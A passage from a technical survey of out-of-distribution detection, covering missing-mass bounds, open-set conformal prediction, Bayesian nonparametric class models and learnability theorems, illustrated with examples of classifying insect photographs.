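because $(1 - 1/m)^m$ is always less than $1/e$. No cell can contribute more than $1/(en)$, so $k$ cells together contribute at most

$$\mathbb{E}[M_n] \leq \frac{k}{en}.$$

For 100 cells and 1,000 photographs, the bound is $100/2{,}718$, or 3.7%. It holds whatever the frequencies of the species. It is also nearly tight, since the expected missing mass is 3.6% when 99 species each have a share of 1 in 1,001 and one common species makes up the rest.

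As noted earlier, no finite sample can rule out any particular species. But the bound shows that the unseen cells together have little expected probability if there are few enough cells. For 50 cells, about 1,840 photographs bring the expected missing mass down to 1%, while Valiant's formula gives about 10,900. His guarantee is stronger because it holds for 99% of samples, whereas $k/(en)$ limits only the average over samples, which an individual sample can exceed. An inequality that Berend and Kontorovich quote implies that, with 1,000 photographs, the missing mass is within about six percentage points of its average at least 95% of the time. With 10,000 photographs, the margin shrinks to two points.

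Cells with zero probability under the training distribution add nothing to the sum, so $k$ only needs to count the others. A designer can add cells for foxes and thumbs without causing any false alarms, as long as this doesn't split the cells for insects.

The bound needs a finite $k$. If there are infinitely many cells that can be listed in order, the missing mass still falls to zero as the sample grows, but it can fall arbitrarily slowly. Berend and Kontorovich prove that for any rate of decrease the designer chooses, some distribution has a larger missing mass at every sample size. The false-alarm rate is then learnable only non-uniformly, because the amount of data needed depends on the unknown distribution.

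### New classes in occupied cells

All this concerns false alarms, but detection still depends on where the unknown class falls. The training sample doesn't show this. An unlisted species that shares a cell with a listed one goes undetected no matter how large the sample is, and collecting more photographs can make detection worse by filling cells that were empty.

Insects provide many such cases. The sequences that Zito and colleagues' program wrongly assigned to a species in the library matched that species' library sequences at 98.3% of positions on average, compared with about 81% for two random library sequences. The right species and the wrong one were almost the same in the barcode region. Cells fine enough to separate them might also split ordinary variation within a species.

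Tan and colleagues address this problem by drawing boundaries around each known species instead of treating everything unknown as one class. They learn these boundaries from pictures of additional species. In effect, this splits cells only where the confusion occurs.

Mohammad and Younis show that classifiers easily mistake a new class for a related one, even when the training data include pictures of it. In their experiments, one type in each broad group never received its own label. Its pictures carried only the name of the group, like bulk carriers labelled only as "cargo ship". Seven standard classifiers that use the taxonomy learned to assign these pictures to a labelled type. On cars, birds and aircraft, they correctly stopped at the broad group for at most 17% of pictures of the unlabelled types. Arbor adds a "type unknown" cell to each group that has such a type, and it stopped at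 the right group for 76% to 85%. This method depends on the taxonomy showing which groups have an unlabelled type. For an insect that no taxonomy lists, nobody knows which groups need the extra cell.

### Rare or foreign?

An empty cell may belong to a native species too rare to appear in the training sample, or to one that recently arrived on imported timber. As shown earlier, we cannot distinguish the two using that sample, and the detector flags both.

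The classifier has no examples of either species, so it should not name the insect in either case. But whether the species is foreign or just rare affects what the biologist should do next. If it is rare but native, more photographs from the same trap will eventually include it, and the classifier can learn it. If it is foreign, the old data will never include it, and its arrival may matter in itself, for instance if it is a pest. The distinction also affects how the detector is evaluated, because only the flag on the native species is a false alarm.

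Whether a species is out-of-distribution also depends on how the training data were collected. *TerraIncognita* contains field photographs of insects that are probably new to science. Many of these species may have lived at their sites for thousands of years, so they would be rare members of the distribution sampled by a trap there. But they are out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on pictures of named museum specimens.

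Repetition can often settle the question. If a species is absent from 1,000 photographs, its share is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, so at most about six of the next 2,000 should show it. If 40 of them land in one cell that was empty, the class is no longer rare. A species with a 2% share would have had less than a one in a hundred million chance of being absent from the training sample, so the distribution has almost certainly changed, though a good summer could be the cause, as with the hawk moths. The total number of flags is also informative. With a missing mass of 1.8%, about 36 of 2,000 ordinary photographs should land in empty cells, so 130 would be a reason to investigate. A single specimen of a foreign beetle would remain ambiguous.

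### Prediction sets with room for an unseen label

Recent work uses the Good–Turing idea to give guarantees about labels missing from the data. It builds on *prediction sets*, which are short lists of labels that contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The usual conformal method computes a p-value for each known label and keeps those whose p-value is above 10%. A label that has never appeared cannot be on the list, so the probability that the list contains the right label is at most 1 minus the probability of a new one. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which half of all labels are new, so sets meant to contain the right label 90% of the time do so at most 50% of the time.

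They add a "joker" that stands for every label not yet seen, and test whether the set needs it. Suppose the new photograph shows a new species. Adding it to the 1,000 earlier ones gives 1,001 photographs with 19 singletons, and the new photograph is one of them. If every photograph was equally likely to arrive last, the probability that the last one is a singleton is 19 in 1,001. The p-value for the hypothesis "this label is new" is thus

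$$\psi = \frac{N_1 + 1}{n + 1} = \frac{19}{1{,}001} \approx 1.9\%.$$

This is almost the Good–Turing estimate, and it doesn't depend on what the photograph shows. Xie and colleagues prove that no valid deterministic p-value based only on the label counts can be smaller. A refined version also uses the photograph. It scores images higher the more they resemble species seen at least twice, and counts only the singletons that score at least as high as the new photograph. If the new photograph scores higher than all 18 singletons, the p-value drops to 1 in 1,001, and the method can leave out the joker with confidence.

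In simulations with 2,000 examples, ordinary prediction sets fell further below their 90% target as new labels became more common, while the sets with a joker stayed on target. In a test on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, with each celebrity as a class and a target of 80%, the ordinary sets fell short when there were few labelled photographs, but the sets with a joker did not. The method is conservative because it divides the permitted error between several tests and adds up their worst cases. Xie and colleagues choose that division by a procedure that the proof doesn't cover, though it kept the coverage on target in their experiments.

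The guarantee holds on average over all photographs, so it is of limited use to a biologist looking for new species. Suppose the permitted error is 10%, with 2 percentage points for wrongly leaving out the joker and 8 for the choice among known species. At the richer site the p-value for "new" never exceeds 1.9%, so the method always leaves the joker out. It then misses every new species but still meets the guarantee, because new species make up only about 1.8% of the photographs. The guarantee is most useful where new labels are common. It also assumes that old and new examples were equally likely to arrive in any order, so an unseen label is always a rare member of the same distribution. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining their method with tests for true outliers.

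*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. The method collects a model's answers to one question asked several times. The right answer may not be among them, so the prediction set can include an extra element called "Everything Else". A Good–Turing estimate of the probability of unseen answers helps to decide when to include it, and an estimate of how fast that probability is falling determines when to stop asking. On three open-ended tasks and two models, the method's sets needed "Everything Else" less often than those of earlier methods at the same coverage. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of answers that appear only once, which depends on when two differently worded answers count as the same, so this method also relies on a coarsening.

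None of these guarantees covers a label from outside the distribution. *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary* (2026) examines a related setting, where a system marks the parts of an image that match names the user supplies, and users keep adding names. A guarantee for the new names requires an assumption that links the system's errors on them to its errors on the old ones. If an adversary may choose the new names, any valid method must select every label at least 90% of the time when the permitted error is 10%. If the full list of possible names is known, annotating a random subset makes the remaining names comparable to the annotated ones, and the guarantee then holds on average over the rest. Biologists could do this with a checklist of regional species if they chose which species to photograph at random, though in practice they would probably start with the common ones.

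### Models with an open number of classes

Bayesian statisticians have a different way to leave room for new classes, which is to build them into the model. In a *Dirichlet process*, each new example either joins an existing class, with a probability proportional to the number of examples already in it, or starts a new one. After $n$ examples, the probability of a new class is

$$P(\text{new}) = \frac{\theta}{\theta + n},$$

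where a larger value of the parameter $\theta$ makes new classes more frequent. With $\theta = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$ it is about 1%. It never reaches zero, so the number of classes has no limit.

Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, combine this rule with the appearance of the input. The model describes each image by the numbers that a neural network computes for it, and assumes that the images of each class form a bell-shaped cloud in the space of those numbers. The centres of the clouds come from a broader bell-shaped distribution. For an image $x$,

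$$P(\text{class } k \mid x) \propto N_k\, p(x \mid \text{class } k), \qquad P(\text{new} \mid x) \propto \theta\, p(x),$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training images in class $k$ and $p(x)$ is the density of $x$ for a class about which nothing is known yet. Suppose there are 100 photographs of each listed species and $\theta = 10$. A photograph that is 50 times as likely under one listed species as under an unknown one gets a probability of $10/(100 \times 50 + 10)$, or 0.2%, of being new. If it is only a fiftieth as likely, and all the other species are even less plausible, the probability rises to $10/(2 + 10)$, or 83%.

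The training data contain no new species, so the model relies on the assumption that the centres of new classes come from the same broad distribution as the centres of known classes. If unlisted moths are instead close to particular listed ones, as Tan and colleagues found for the hardest cases, the model will often misclassify them as listed species.

Linderman and colleagues also prove that $\theta$ only moves the threshold and doesn't affect how the model ranks images from familiar to strange. The part of the model that lets the number of classes grow therefore doesn't improve the ranking. When all clouds share one shape, the ranking is nearly the same as that of a simpler detector, the relative Mahalanobis distance, which compares an image's distance from the nearest class with its distance from the data as a whole.

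Letting each class have its own shape improved the best results slightly. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, the best variant reached an AUROC of 81.0% for near-OOD images, compared with 80.0% for the simpler detector and 75.8% for softmax confidence. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images, a more flexible variant was best, at 90.6% compared with 89.8% for the simpler detector. But that variant reached only 70.7% on ImageNet, so choosing the wrong variant could lower AUROC by much more than choosing the right one raises it.

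Zito and colleagues use a *Pitman–Yor process*, in which new classes become more likely as the number of known classes grows. With $k$ known classes and a second parameter $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, the probability of a new one is

$$P(\text{new}) = \frac{\theta + \sigma k}{\theta + n}.$$

For 19 sequences in four groups, with $\theta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the probability that the next sequence belongs to a new group is $2/20$, or 10%. Setting $\sigma$ to zero gives the Dirichlet process, and the probability falls to 5%. The model therefore assigns a higher probability to new species in places that already have many. The program, BayesANT, applies the rule at every level of the taxonomy, so it can report a new species in a known genus or a new genus.

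They trained the classifier on a random 80% of the Finnish library and tested it on the rest. Of the 884 test sequences from groups missing in training, it labelled 77.9% as new. It labelled 958 sequences as new altogether, so roughly 270 of those belonged to known species, a false-alarm rate of 4% to 5%. It put only 31.1% of the new sequences in exactly the right place in the taxonomy. A harder test gave small families the same weight as large ones. It included 2,672 new sequences, and the classifier labelled 93.8% of them as new. The rate was probably higher because many whole genera and families were missing, and these lie further from anything in the library. Overall, the classifier placed 70.6% of sequences correctly in this test, compared with 59.4% for a version that could not assign sequences to new groups. The experimenters had removed the missing groups from a library of Finnish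 animals, so the test resembles the arrival of a rare native species more than a foreign one.

A model can also use repetition to decide which unfamiliar inputs form a class. *Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for Open-World Intent Discovery Under an evolving Label Space* (2026) deals with intents, the purposes behind users' requests. It fits a Dirichlet process model, with a fixed maximum number of groups, to the known data and sets aside any request that doesn't clearly belong to a known intent. A second model, fitted only to the requests set aside, then looks for dense and coherent groups among them. Several similar requests can become a new intent, but an isolated request has no others to be grouped with.

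## Under what assumptions can detection be proved to work?

The missing-mass bound limits how often an empty-cell detector raises false alarms. Proving that the detector also catches unknown classes requires an assumption about where those classes can fall. Fang, Li and colleagues set out a framework for comparing such assumptions in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended it in 2024. Their results were mostly negative, but Garov and Chaudhuri later found that several become positive if the amount of data is allowed to depend on the unknown distribution.

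### The formal problem

Fang and colleagues call a pair of distributions $(D_{\text{in}}, D_{\text{out}})$ a *domain*, where $D_{\text{in}}$ produces the ordinary inputs and $D_{\text{out}}$ the unknown ones. The designer knows a family of admissible domains, for instance all pairs whose two distributions never produce the same input, but not which of them is the true one. The learning algorithm receives examples from $D_{\text{in}}$ only and returns a detector $h$ from a set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidates.

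Let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ be the false-alarm rate and $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ the miss rate, which is 1 minus the detection rate. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is out-of-distribution, the detector's *risk* is

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

In the example of 2,000 photographs, $\alpha$ was 5% and the detector had a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 40%, so its risk was $0.95 \times 5\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 6.75\%$. A detector that never flags anything would have a risk of only 5%, so a low risk at a single small $\alpha$ may be little evidence that a detector works. The definition of learnability therefore covers every $\alpha$. Detection is *learnable* for a family of domains if some algorithm's expected risk exceeds that of the best candidate by at most $\epsilon(n)$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\epsilon(n)$ falls to zero as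 $n$ grows. The same $\epsilon(n)$ must hold for every domain in the family and every $\alpha$.

In the full version of the problem, giving a listed moth the wrong listed name also counts as an error. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this adds no difficulty if $D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ don't overlap, because the designer can put an ordinary classifier behind a detector. If they do overlap, this combination may not be the best system. Suppose two equally common listed species and an unlisted one look identical, and 40% of the insects are unlisted. The best detector on its own accepts everything, since most of the insects are listed. The classifier then misnames half of the listed insects, so the system errs on 70% of all insects, while flagging everything would err on only 60%.

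### A straight line in α

The training data contain no information about $\alpha$, so the algorithm returns the same detector whatever $\alpha$ is. The false-alarm rate and miss rate of that detector are fixed numbers, and its risk moves along a straight line from one to the other as $\alpha$ grows. The risk of the best candidate has to follow a straight line too, or the algorithm cannot stay close to it:

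$$\inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

Fang and colleagues prove that this *linear condition* is necessary for learnability. It is also sufficient if the family contains only one pair of distributions, mixed in any proportion.

The linear condition fails when the two distributions overlap. Suppose 10% of the photographs of listed moths and 40% of those of an unlisted moth are too blurred to tell apart, while the sharp ones are easy to sort. A detector that accepts blurred photographs has a risk of $0.4\alpha$, and one that flags them has a risk of $0.1(1-\alpha)$. Accepting them is better when $\alpha$ is below 20%, and flagging them is better above that, so the lowest possible risk rises to 8% at $\alpha = 20\%$ and then falls. The linear condition would require it to be zero for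 every $\alpha$, because the first detector has no false alarms and the second has no misses. Fang and colleagues plotted the risk of an existing detector, trained on up to 25,000 examples, alongside the lowest possible risk. The detector's risk followed a straight line whether or not the distributions overlapped, but the lowest possible risk did so only when there was no overlap.

A family that contains every pair of distributions includes pairs that overlap, so detection is not learnable for it, except in the trivial case where all candidate detectors flag the same inputs.

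### Finitely many possible inputs

The *support* of a distribution is the region where it puts its probability. Detection can remain unlearnable even if we admit only domains where ordinary and unknown inputs have disjoint supports, so that no input can be both. The reason involves the *VC dimension* of the set of candidates, the standard measure of its flexibility. This is the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible combination. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, since they can split some three points in all eight ways but no four points in all sixteen. In ordinary two-class learning, a set of candidates is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

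Fang and colleagues prove that a set of candidate detectors with finite VC dimension cannot learn detection when ordinary and out-of-distribution inputs come from distributions with disjoint supports. The proof assumes that every input is flagged by at least one candidate and that there is no limit on how many inputs a candidate can accept. Any collection of inputs could be the ordinary ones, and a set of candidates with finite VC dimension cannot fit every collection. Neural networks of a fixed size normally have a finite VC dimension, so the result applies to them.

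The impossibility result no longer applies when there are only finitely many possible inputs. In a fully connected network, every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. For these networks, Fang and colleagues prove that some network size makes detection learnable for all disjoint pairs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite, and that every larger network then works as well. The theorem covers networks with an extra output for "none of these" and networks whose softmax confidence is compared with a threshold. With a single known class, detection is learnable only if the candidates include essentially every way of dividing the inputs into accepted and flagged ones. A smaller set of candidates can therefore make detection impossible, whereas in ordinary learning it usually reduces the data needed.

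A finite input space is a coarsening in which every possible input has its own cell. The simplest detector accepts an input only if it occurs in the training data. If $D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ have disjoint supports, no training input can come from $D_{\text{out}}$, so this detector rejects every out-of-distribution input. Its false-alarm rate is the missing mass, the probability that a new draw from $D_{\text{in}}$ does not occur in the training data. With $k$ possible inputs and $n$ training examples, this is at most $k/(en)$ on average. The bound falls to 1% at about 37 training examples per possible input.

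Every digital photograph comes from a finite set, so the condition always holds, but the set is too large for the theorem to be useful. There are about $10^{236}$ black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. The theorem becomes informative only once someone has reduced the inputs to a manageable number of cells. The assumption of disjoint supports then applies to the cells, so no unlisted species may share a cell with a listed one.

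The 2024 version repeats much of this analysis for AUROC. Because AUROC doesn't depend on $\alpha$, Fang and colleagues replace the linear condition with one about mixtures of unknown classes. If two unlisted moths each resemble a different listed one, the best ranking for detecting each unlisted moth puts the listed moth it resembles near the strange end, so no single ranking is best for both. If there are finitely many possible inputs and the known and unknown classes have disjoint supports, detection is learnable under AUROC exactly when, for every admissible domain, some candidate ranking perfectly separates known from unknown classes.

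### Unknown classes that cannot hide

Detection can also be learnable without a finite input space. Fang and colleagues consider families in which an equal mixture of $D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ has a density between $1/b$ and $b$ throughout a space of finite volume. The two distributions together then cover the whole space, and neither can concentrate in a tiny region. Detection is learnable in these families if the set of candidates has finite VC dimension and some candidate makes no errors.

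Among the candidates that accept every training example, choosing the one that accepts the smallest volume limits how much of the unknown class the detector misses. Suppose this detector wrongly flags a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. Ordinary inputs have density at least $2/b$ wherever they occur, so the wrongly flagged volume is at most $b\varepsilon/2$. The wrongly accepted volume is no larger, because otherwise the error-free candidate would accept a smaller volume than the chosen one. The unknown class has density at most $2b$, so the detector misses at most $2b \times b\varepsilon/2 = b^2\varepsilon$ of it. For $b = 2$, a false-alarm rate of 0.25% limits the miss rate to 1%.

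The assumption is strong. It rules out an unlisted species that occupies a small region between two listed ones, where the hardest cases tend to be.

For families with only finitely many ordinary distributions, Fang and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition. For each ordinary distribution, a single candidate must come close to both the lowest possible false-alarm rate and the lowest possible miss rate against every unknown class the family pairs with that distribution. They argue that assuming finitely many distributions fits practice, since designers work with a limited number of datasets.

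### Accepting only what is certainly safe

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish uniform from non-uniform learnability. Detection is *uniformly* learnable if a single bound on the number of examples needed for a given error holds for every distribution in the family. It is *non-uniformly* learnable if the algorithm always stops and succeeds, but may need more examples for some distributions than for others. They focus on disjoint supports and let the detector accept any set of inputs. In that setting, they show that the value of $\alpha$ makes no difference.

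Their central procedure takes the training examples $S$ and considers every admissible domain that could have produced them. It accepts an input only if none of those domains could produce it as out-of-distribution:

$$\mathcal{B}(S) = \bigcap_{D \,:\, S \subseteq \operatorname{supp}(D_{\text{in}})} \operatorname{supp}(D_{\text{out}})^{c},$$

where $c$ marks the complement. Suppose biologists measure wing lengths in whole millimetres and know that every unlisted moth differs from every listed one by at least 3 mm. They have seen listed moths of 14 and 16 mm. The procedure accepts lengths from 12 to 18 mm, because an unlisted moth of 18 mm would be only 2 mm from a listed one. A length of 19 mm could belong to an unlisted moth, so the procedure flags it.

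This detector never misses an unknown input as long as the assumption holds. It may still raise many false alarms, but proofs of learnability show that the false-alarm rate approaches zero as the number of examples grows. To decide when to stop collecting examples, the biologists can test the detector on 300 new photographs of listed moths. If it flags none, its false-alarm rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. If it flags any, they collect more examples.

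The results of Garov and Chaudhuri for the different assumptions are as follows:

| What the designer assumes | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than $\tau$ apart | Yes | Yes, if ordinary inputs fit in a region of known size; otherwise not in general |
| Disjoint supports, and one of the two densities is smooth | Yes | Yes, if ordinary inputs fit in a region of known size; otherwise not in general |
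| Disjoint supports, and ordinary inputs form a convex region | Yes in one dimension, no in two or more | Yes in one dimension, no in two or more |
| The same, and ordinary inputs also have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even in a region of known size |

### Why disjoint supports are not enough

Suppose wing lengths are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and in one domain the lengths of listed moths are uniformly distributed. In a second domain, listed moths never have a length in a narrow gap of width $\varepsilon$, and every unlisted moth has the same length $y$ inside that gap. A sample of $M$ lengths from the first domain misses the gap with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^M$, which is at least $1 - M\varepsilon$. So for any $M$, a narrow enough gap makes the two domains practically indistinguishable from $M$ samples.

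To do well in the rival domain, the detector must flag $y$, so it must also flag $y$ in the first domain, where that length is not unusual. The same holds for every length between 0 and 1, so the detector flags nearly all listed moths. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no algorithm can keep its expected risk below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on all such domains, even if it can choose how many examples to draw. For $\alpha = 5\%$, this bound is 4.75%, while a detector that accepts everything has a risk of 5%.

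The construction also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if the candidates are learnable in the ordinary sense and, in every domain, some candidate comes close to both the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate. In this example the ideal detector accepts every length except $y$. Each candidate of this form flags exactly one length, so their VC dimension is 1 and they are easy to learn in the ordinary sense. Every domain also has an ideal candidate. Yet no algorithm can find it, because the length to leave out can't be determined from the examples.

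### Supports a fixed distance apart

Now assume that every unknown input lies more than a distance $\tau$ from every ordinary one, and that the designer knows $\tau$. Any input within $\tau$ of a training example must then be ordinary, so the detector accepts it and flags everything else.

A coarsening shows how many examples this takes. Biologists record the wing length and body length of each insect, scaled so that all ordinary insects fit in a unit square. They take $\tau = 0.1$ and cut the square into smaller squares whose diagonal is at most 0.1. A square with side $0.1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.071$ has this diagonal, so 15 squares along each edge, or 225 in all, are enough. If a cell contains a training example, the whole cell is within 0.1 of that example and the detector accepts all of it. A false alarm can only happen in an empty cell, so the missing-mass bound applies:

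$$\mathbb{E}[\text{false-alarm rate}] \leq \frac{225}{en} \leq 1\% \quad \text{when } n \geq 8{,}278.$$

About 8,300 insects are enough to limit the false-alarm rate averaged over samples, whatever the insects' distribution inside the square. Garov and Chaudhuri instead limit the chance of drawing a sample that gives too high a false-alarm rate. They require the sample to include an example from every cell whose probability exceeds its share of the permitted error. For a false-alarm rate of at most 1% in 99% of samples, their argument gives about 225,000 insects.

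The number of cells grows very quickly with the number of measurements. In ten dimensions, a cube with a diagonal of 0.1 has a side of about 0.032, so the designer needs 32 cells along each edge and $32^{10}$, or about $10^{15}$, in total. The bound then requires about $4 \times 10^{16}$ examples. Halving the separation $\tau$ also increases the number of cells, from 225 to 841 in the square and by a factor of about a thousand in ten dimensions.

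The uniform result depends on the square's known size. Without a known limit on the size of the region, ordinary insects could occupy any subset of infinitely many spots spaced $2\tau$ apart, and no fixed number of examples would be enough to learn which. Non-uniform learning still works, because a large enough region holds nearly all the probability of any single distribution.

The uniform guarantee is of no practical use for raw images. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions, and two such images are at most 28 apart if brightness runs from 0 to 1. Even with a separation of $\tau = 5$, the construction needs $6^{784}$ cells, or about $10^{610}$. Ordinary photographs fall in only a tiny fraction of these cells, and cells with zero probability don't count towards the bound. An image detector may therefore do far better than the bound, but nobody can compute in advance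 how many photographs it needs.

The separation assumption is a more serious problem. Moving a moth slightly to the left changes many pixels, whereas an unlisted species in the same pose may differ from a listed one by only a few spots on the wing. Measured by raw pixels, some unknown insects are therefore closer to a training example than other pictures of the same listed moth are. A detector with a large $\tau$ would accept these insects, and one with a small $\tau$ would flag most ordinary photographs. Raw text has the same problem, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a paraphrase may share few of its words. The theorem is useful for images and text only after they are converted into short lists of numbers that are close together for inputs of the same kind and far apart for inputs of different kinds. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the internal representations of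 a suitably trained network have this property.

### Smooth densities

Many unlisted moths differ only slightly from listed ones, and no fixed distance separates the two. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that near-OOD detection can still be learnable if a density cannot change abruptly. They require *Hölder continuity*, which for a density $f$ means that

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \leq C\,\lVert x-y \rVert^{\gamma}$$

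for all $x$ and $y$, with known constants $C$ and $\gamma$.

Suppose the unknown class has a density that changes by at most $Cd^\gamma$ between points a distance $d$ apart. If the supports are disjoint, this density is zero at every ordinary input, so it is small near every training example. The detector divides the space into cells and accepts inputs in cells that contain a training example. In the unit square with $C = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$, cells with a diagonal of 0.001 keep the unknown density at or below 0.01 in every accepted cell. The accepted area is at most 1, so the detector misses at most 1% of the unknown class. However, the square then has two million cells, and reducing the expected false-alarm rate to 1% takes about 74 million examples, compared with 8,300 when the supports are 0.1 apart.

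If the ordinary density is the smooth one, it must fall gradually to zero where the unknown class begins. A single ordinary insect can still turn up near that edge, so the detector accepts only cells with many examples and flags the rest. It wrongly flags only a few ordinary insects, because the density near the edge is low.

If an unlisted species has specimens that all look nearly identical, its density rises and falls steeply, so assuming that the unknown density is smooth rules it out. Assuming instead that the ordinary density is smooth allows such a species, but listed insects must then become rare near it.

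### Convex supports

A region is *convex* if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If the ordinary inputs form a convex region, every point between training examples is also ordinary, so the detector can accept the *convex hull* of the examples, which is the shape a rubber band would enclose if stretched around them.

With a single measurement, the hull runs from the smallest to the largest example. A new ordinary insect falls outside the hull only if it is smaller or larger than all $n$ examples, which happens with probability at most $2/(n+1)$. So 199 examples are enough to keep the expected false-alarm rate at or below 1%.

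The guarantee fails in two dimensions. Suppose the ordinary inputs lie in a disc, with nearly all their probability spread evenly along the rim. The hull of any finite sample touches the rim only at the sampled points, so nearly every new ordinary insect falls just outside it. An unknown class could also occupy a sliver at the rim that the sample missed, as with the narrow gap in wing lengths. Garov and Chaudhuri exclude this case by requiring the ordinary inputs to have a density. The rim then has zero probability, and the hull eventually fills the region as the sample grows. This can take arbitrarily many samples, because the density may be concentrated in the corners of a polygon with any number of corners, any of which could be missing. Detection is therefore learnable only non-uniformly.

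Convexity is a more plausible assumption for one species than for ten combined. The convex hull around ten clusters of moths also covers the gaps between them, where a moth from an unlisted species may well fall. A biologist could instead draw one hull per species, assuming that each species' cluster is convex.

### VC dimension stops being a guide

In standard two-class learning, the VC dimension determines which hypothesis classes are learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri tried to extend this idea to out-of-distribution detection by defining a VC dimension for the family of domains. In their definition, a family *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of splitting the set in two, some admissible domain makes one part ordinary and the other unknown. The family's VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

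Only one direction of the usual connection between this dimension and learnability still holds. If the dimension is infinite and the designer cannot exclude any distribution on the admissible supports, uniform learning is impossible. Garov and Chaudhuri call this a No Free Lunch theorem, after the classical result that no learner succeeds on every distribution. The proof takes $3N$ shattered inputs, makes a random $2N$ of them ordinary and the rest unknown, and gives the algorithm $N$ examples. At least $2N$ inputs remain unseen, and the examples don't reveal which of those are ordinary. The expected risk is therefore at least the smaller of $\alpha$ and $(1-\alpha)/2$. When no more than a third of inputs are unknown, that minimum is $\alpha$, the risk of a detector that accepts everything, so in the worst case the algorithm does no better than that detector.

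The other half fails, because the family with the narrow gap and the single length $y$ has VC dimension 1 but is not learnable, even non-uniformly. Its VC dimension is 1 because no domain in it can make two lengths unknown. A small VC dimension normally means that examples narrow down the right answer, but in detection the examples are all known inputs, and the right answer may depend entirely on the unknown ones.

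### Theorems since 2025

Learning theorists have studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name *positive-only learning*. The learner sees only examples that satisfy an unknown rule, but must learn to classify both those that satisfy it and those that break it. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) note in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* that detection with one known class can be viewed as positive-only learning. They also quote Valiant's 1984 remark that it makes sense to discuss the distribution of elephants' attributes, but perhaps not that of non-elephants.

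If the learner may return any set of inputs, a class of candidate rules is learnable exactly when the class, together with all finite intersections of its rules, has finite VC dimension. Theorists have known this for decades. The learner accepts the inputs that every rule consistent with the examples accepts, which is another form of Garov and Chaudhuri's cautious procedure.

Suppose a biologist assumes that each measurement of an ordinary insect lies within some unknown range. The possible rules are then boxes, and any intersection of boxes is a box or empty. The learner accepts the smallest box around the examples. With ten measurements, a new ordinary insect falls outside only if it is more extreme than every example at one of the box's 20 ends, so the expected false-alarm rate after $n$ examples is at most $20/(n+1)$, or 1% with 1,999 examples. The separated supports needed $10^{15}$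 cells in the same space. The box learner needs so few examples because it assumes that no unlisted insect ever falls inside the box. Half-planes are simpler shapes than boxes but are not learnable, because their intersections include every convex polygon and so have infinite VC dimension.

Ben-David and colleagues study a harder version of the problem, in which the detector must itself be one of the candidate rules, as when a designer requires a model of a certain form. They prove that this version is learnable if and only if the candidates have finite VC dimension and satisfy a condition called uniform exterior separability. Under this condition, any set of examples has a limited-length list of candidate rules consistent with it. Each input not certain to be ordinary satisfies only a small share of the rules on that list. The learner picks a rule from the list at random, so any particular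 unknown input has only a small chance of being accepted as ordinary. The researchers also prove that finite VC dimension alone is not sufficient, even for non-uniform learning.

The random choice is sometimes essential. In one example, each candidate rule accepts a huge set $A$ and one of infinitely many extra points. Examples from $A$ don't reveal which extra point is right, so a detector that must follow one of the rules may accept a wrong one. Drawing the point at random from a list of 100 limits the chance of accepting any given wrong point to 1%. A learner without randomness must instead let its choice vary with the sample. In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) prove that for a class of this kind, the standard axioms of mathematics don't determine whether such a learner exists. The set $A$ has to be far larger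 than the set of real numbers, so the result doesn't limit detectors that run on computers. On every countable domain, three explicit conditions on the candidates determine whether such a learner exists. But the proof does rule out any general criterion of the same kind as VC dimension, whose value can always be demonstrated with finitely many inputs and candidates.

Other recent theorems assume the learner has more than ordinary examples. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) returns to Valiant's original model, where the learner can also ask for the labels of inputs it chooses. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) adds unlabelled samples from a reference distribution that gives reasonable probability to everything likely to occur in use. Every set of candidates with finite VC dimension is then learnable, including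 half-planes.

### Can anyone check the assumptions?

No number of ordinary photographs can show that unlisted moths are at least a distance $\tau$ from listed ones, because the photographs contain no unlisted moths. For the same reason, they cannot show that the supports are disjoint or that the unknown densities are smooth. Convexity and bounded size concern only the ordinary inputs, but any finite sample leaves them open to doubt, since a rare listed moth may lie outside the region seen so far.

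Any detector that doesn't flag every input will miss some possible unknown class. *GradPCA* (2025) therefore proposes judging detectors by whether they recognise inputs outside the support of the training distribution, a criterion that doesn't depend on the unknown distribution. This makes the goal clearer, but a finite sample doesn't determine the support, so the designer still has to assume something about its shape. An assumption is also needed when a detector is recalibrated on unlabelled inputs during use. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that any method without labels requires some assumption to separate situations that look identical in the data.

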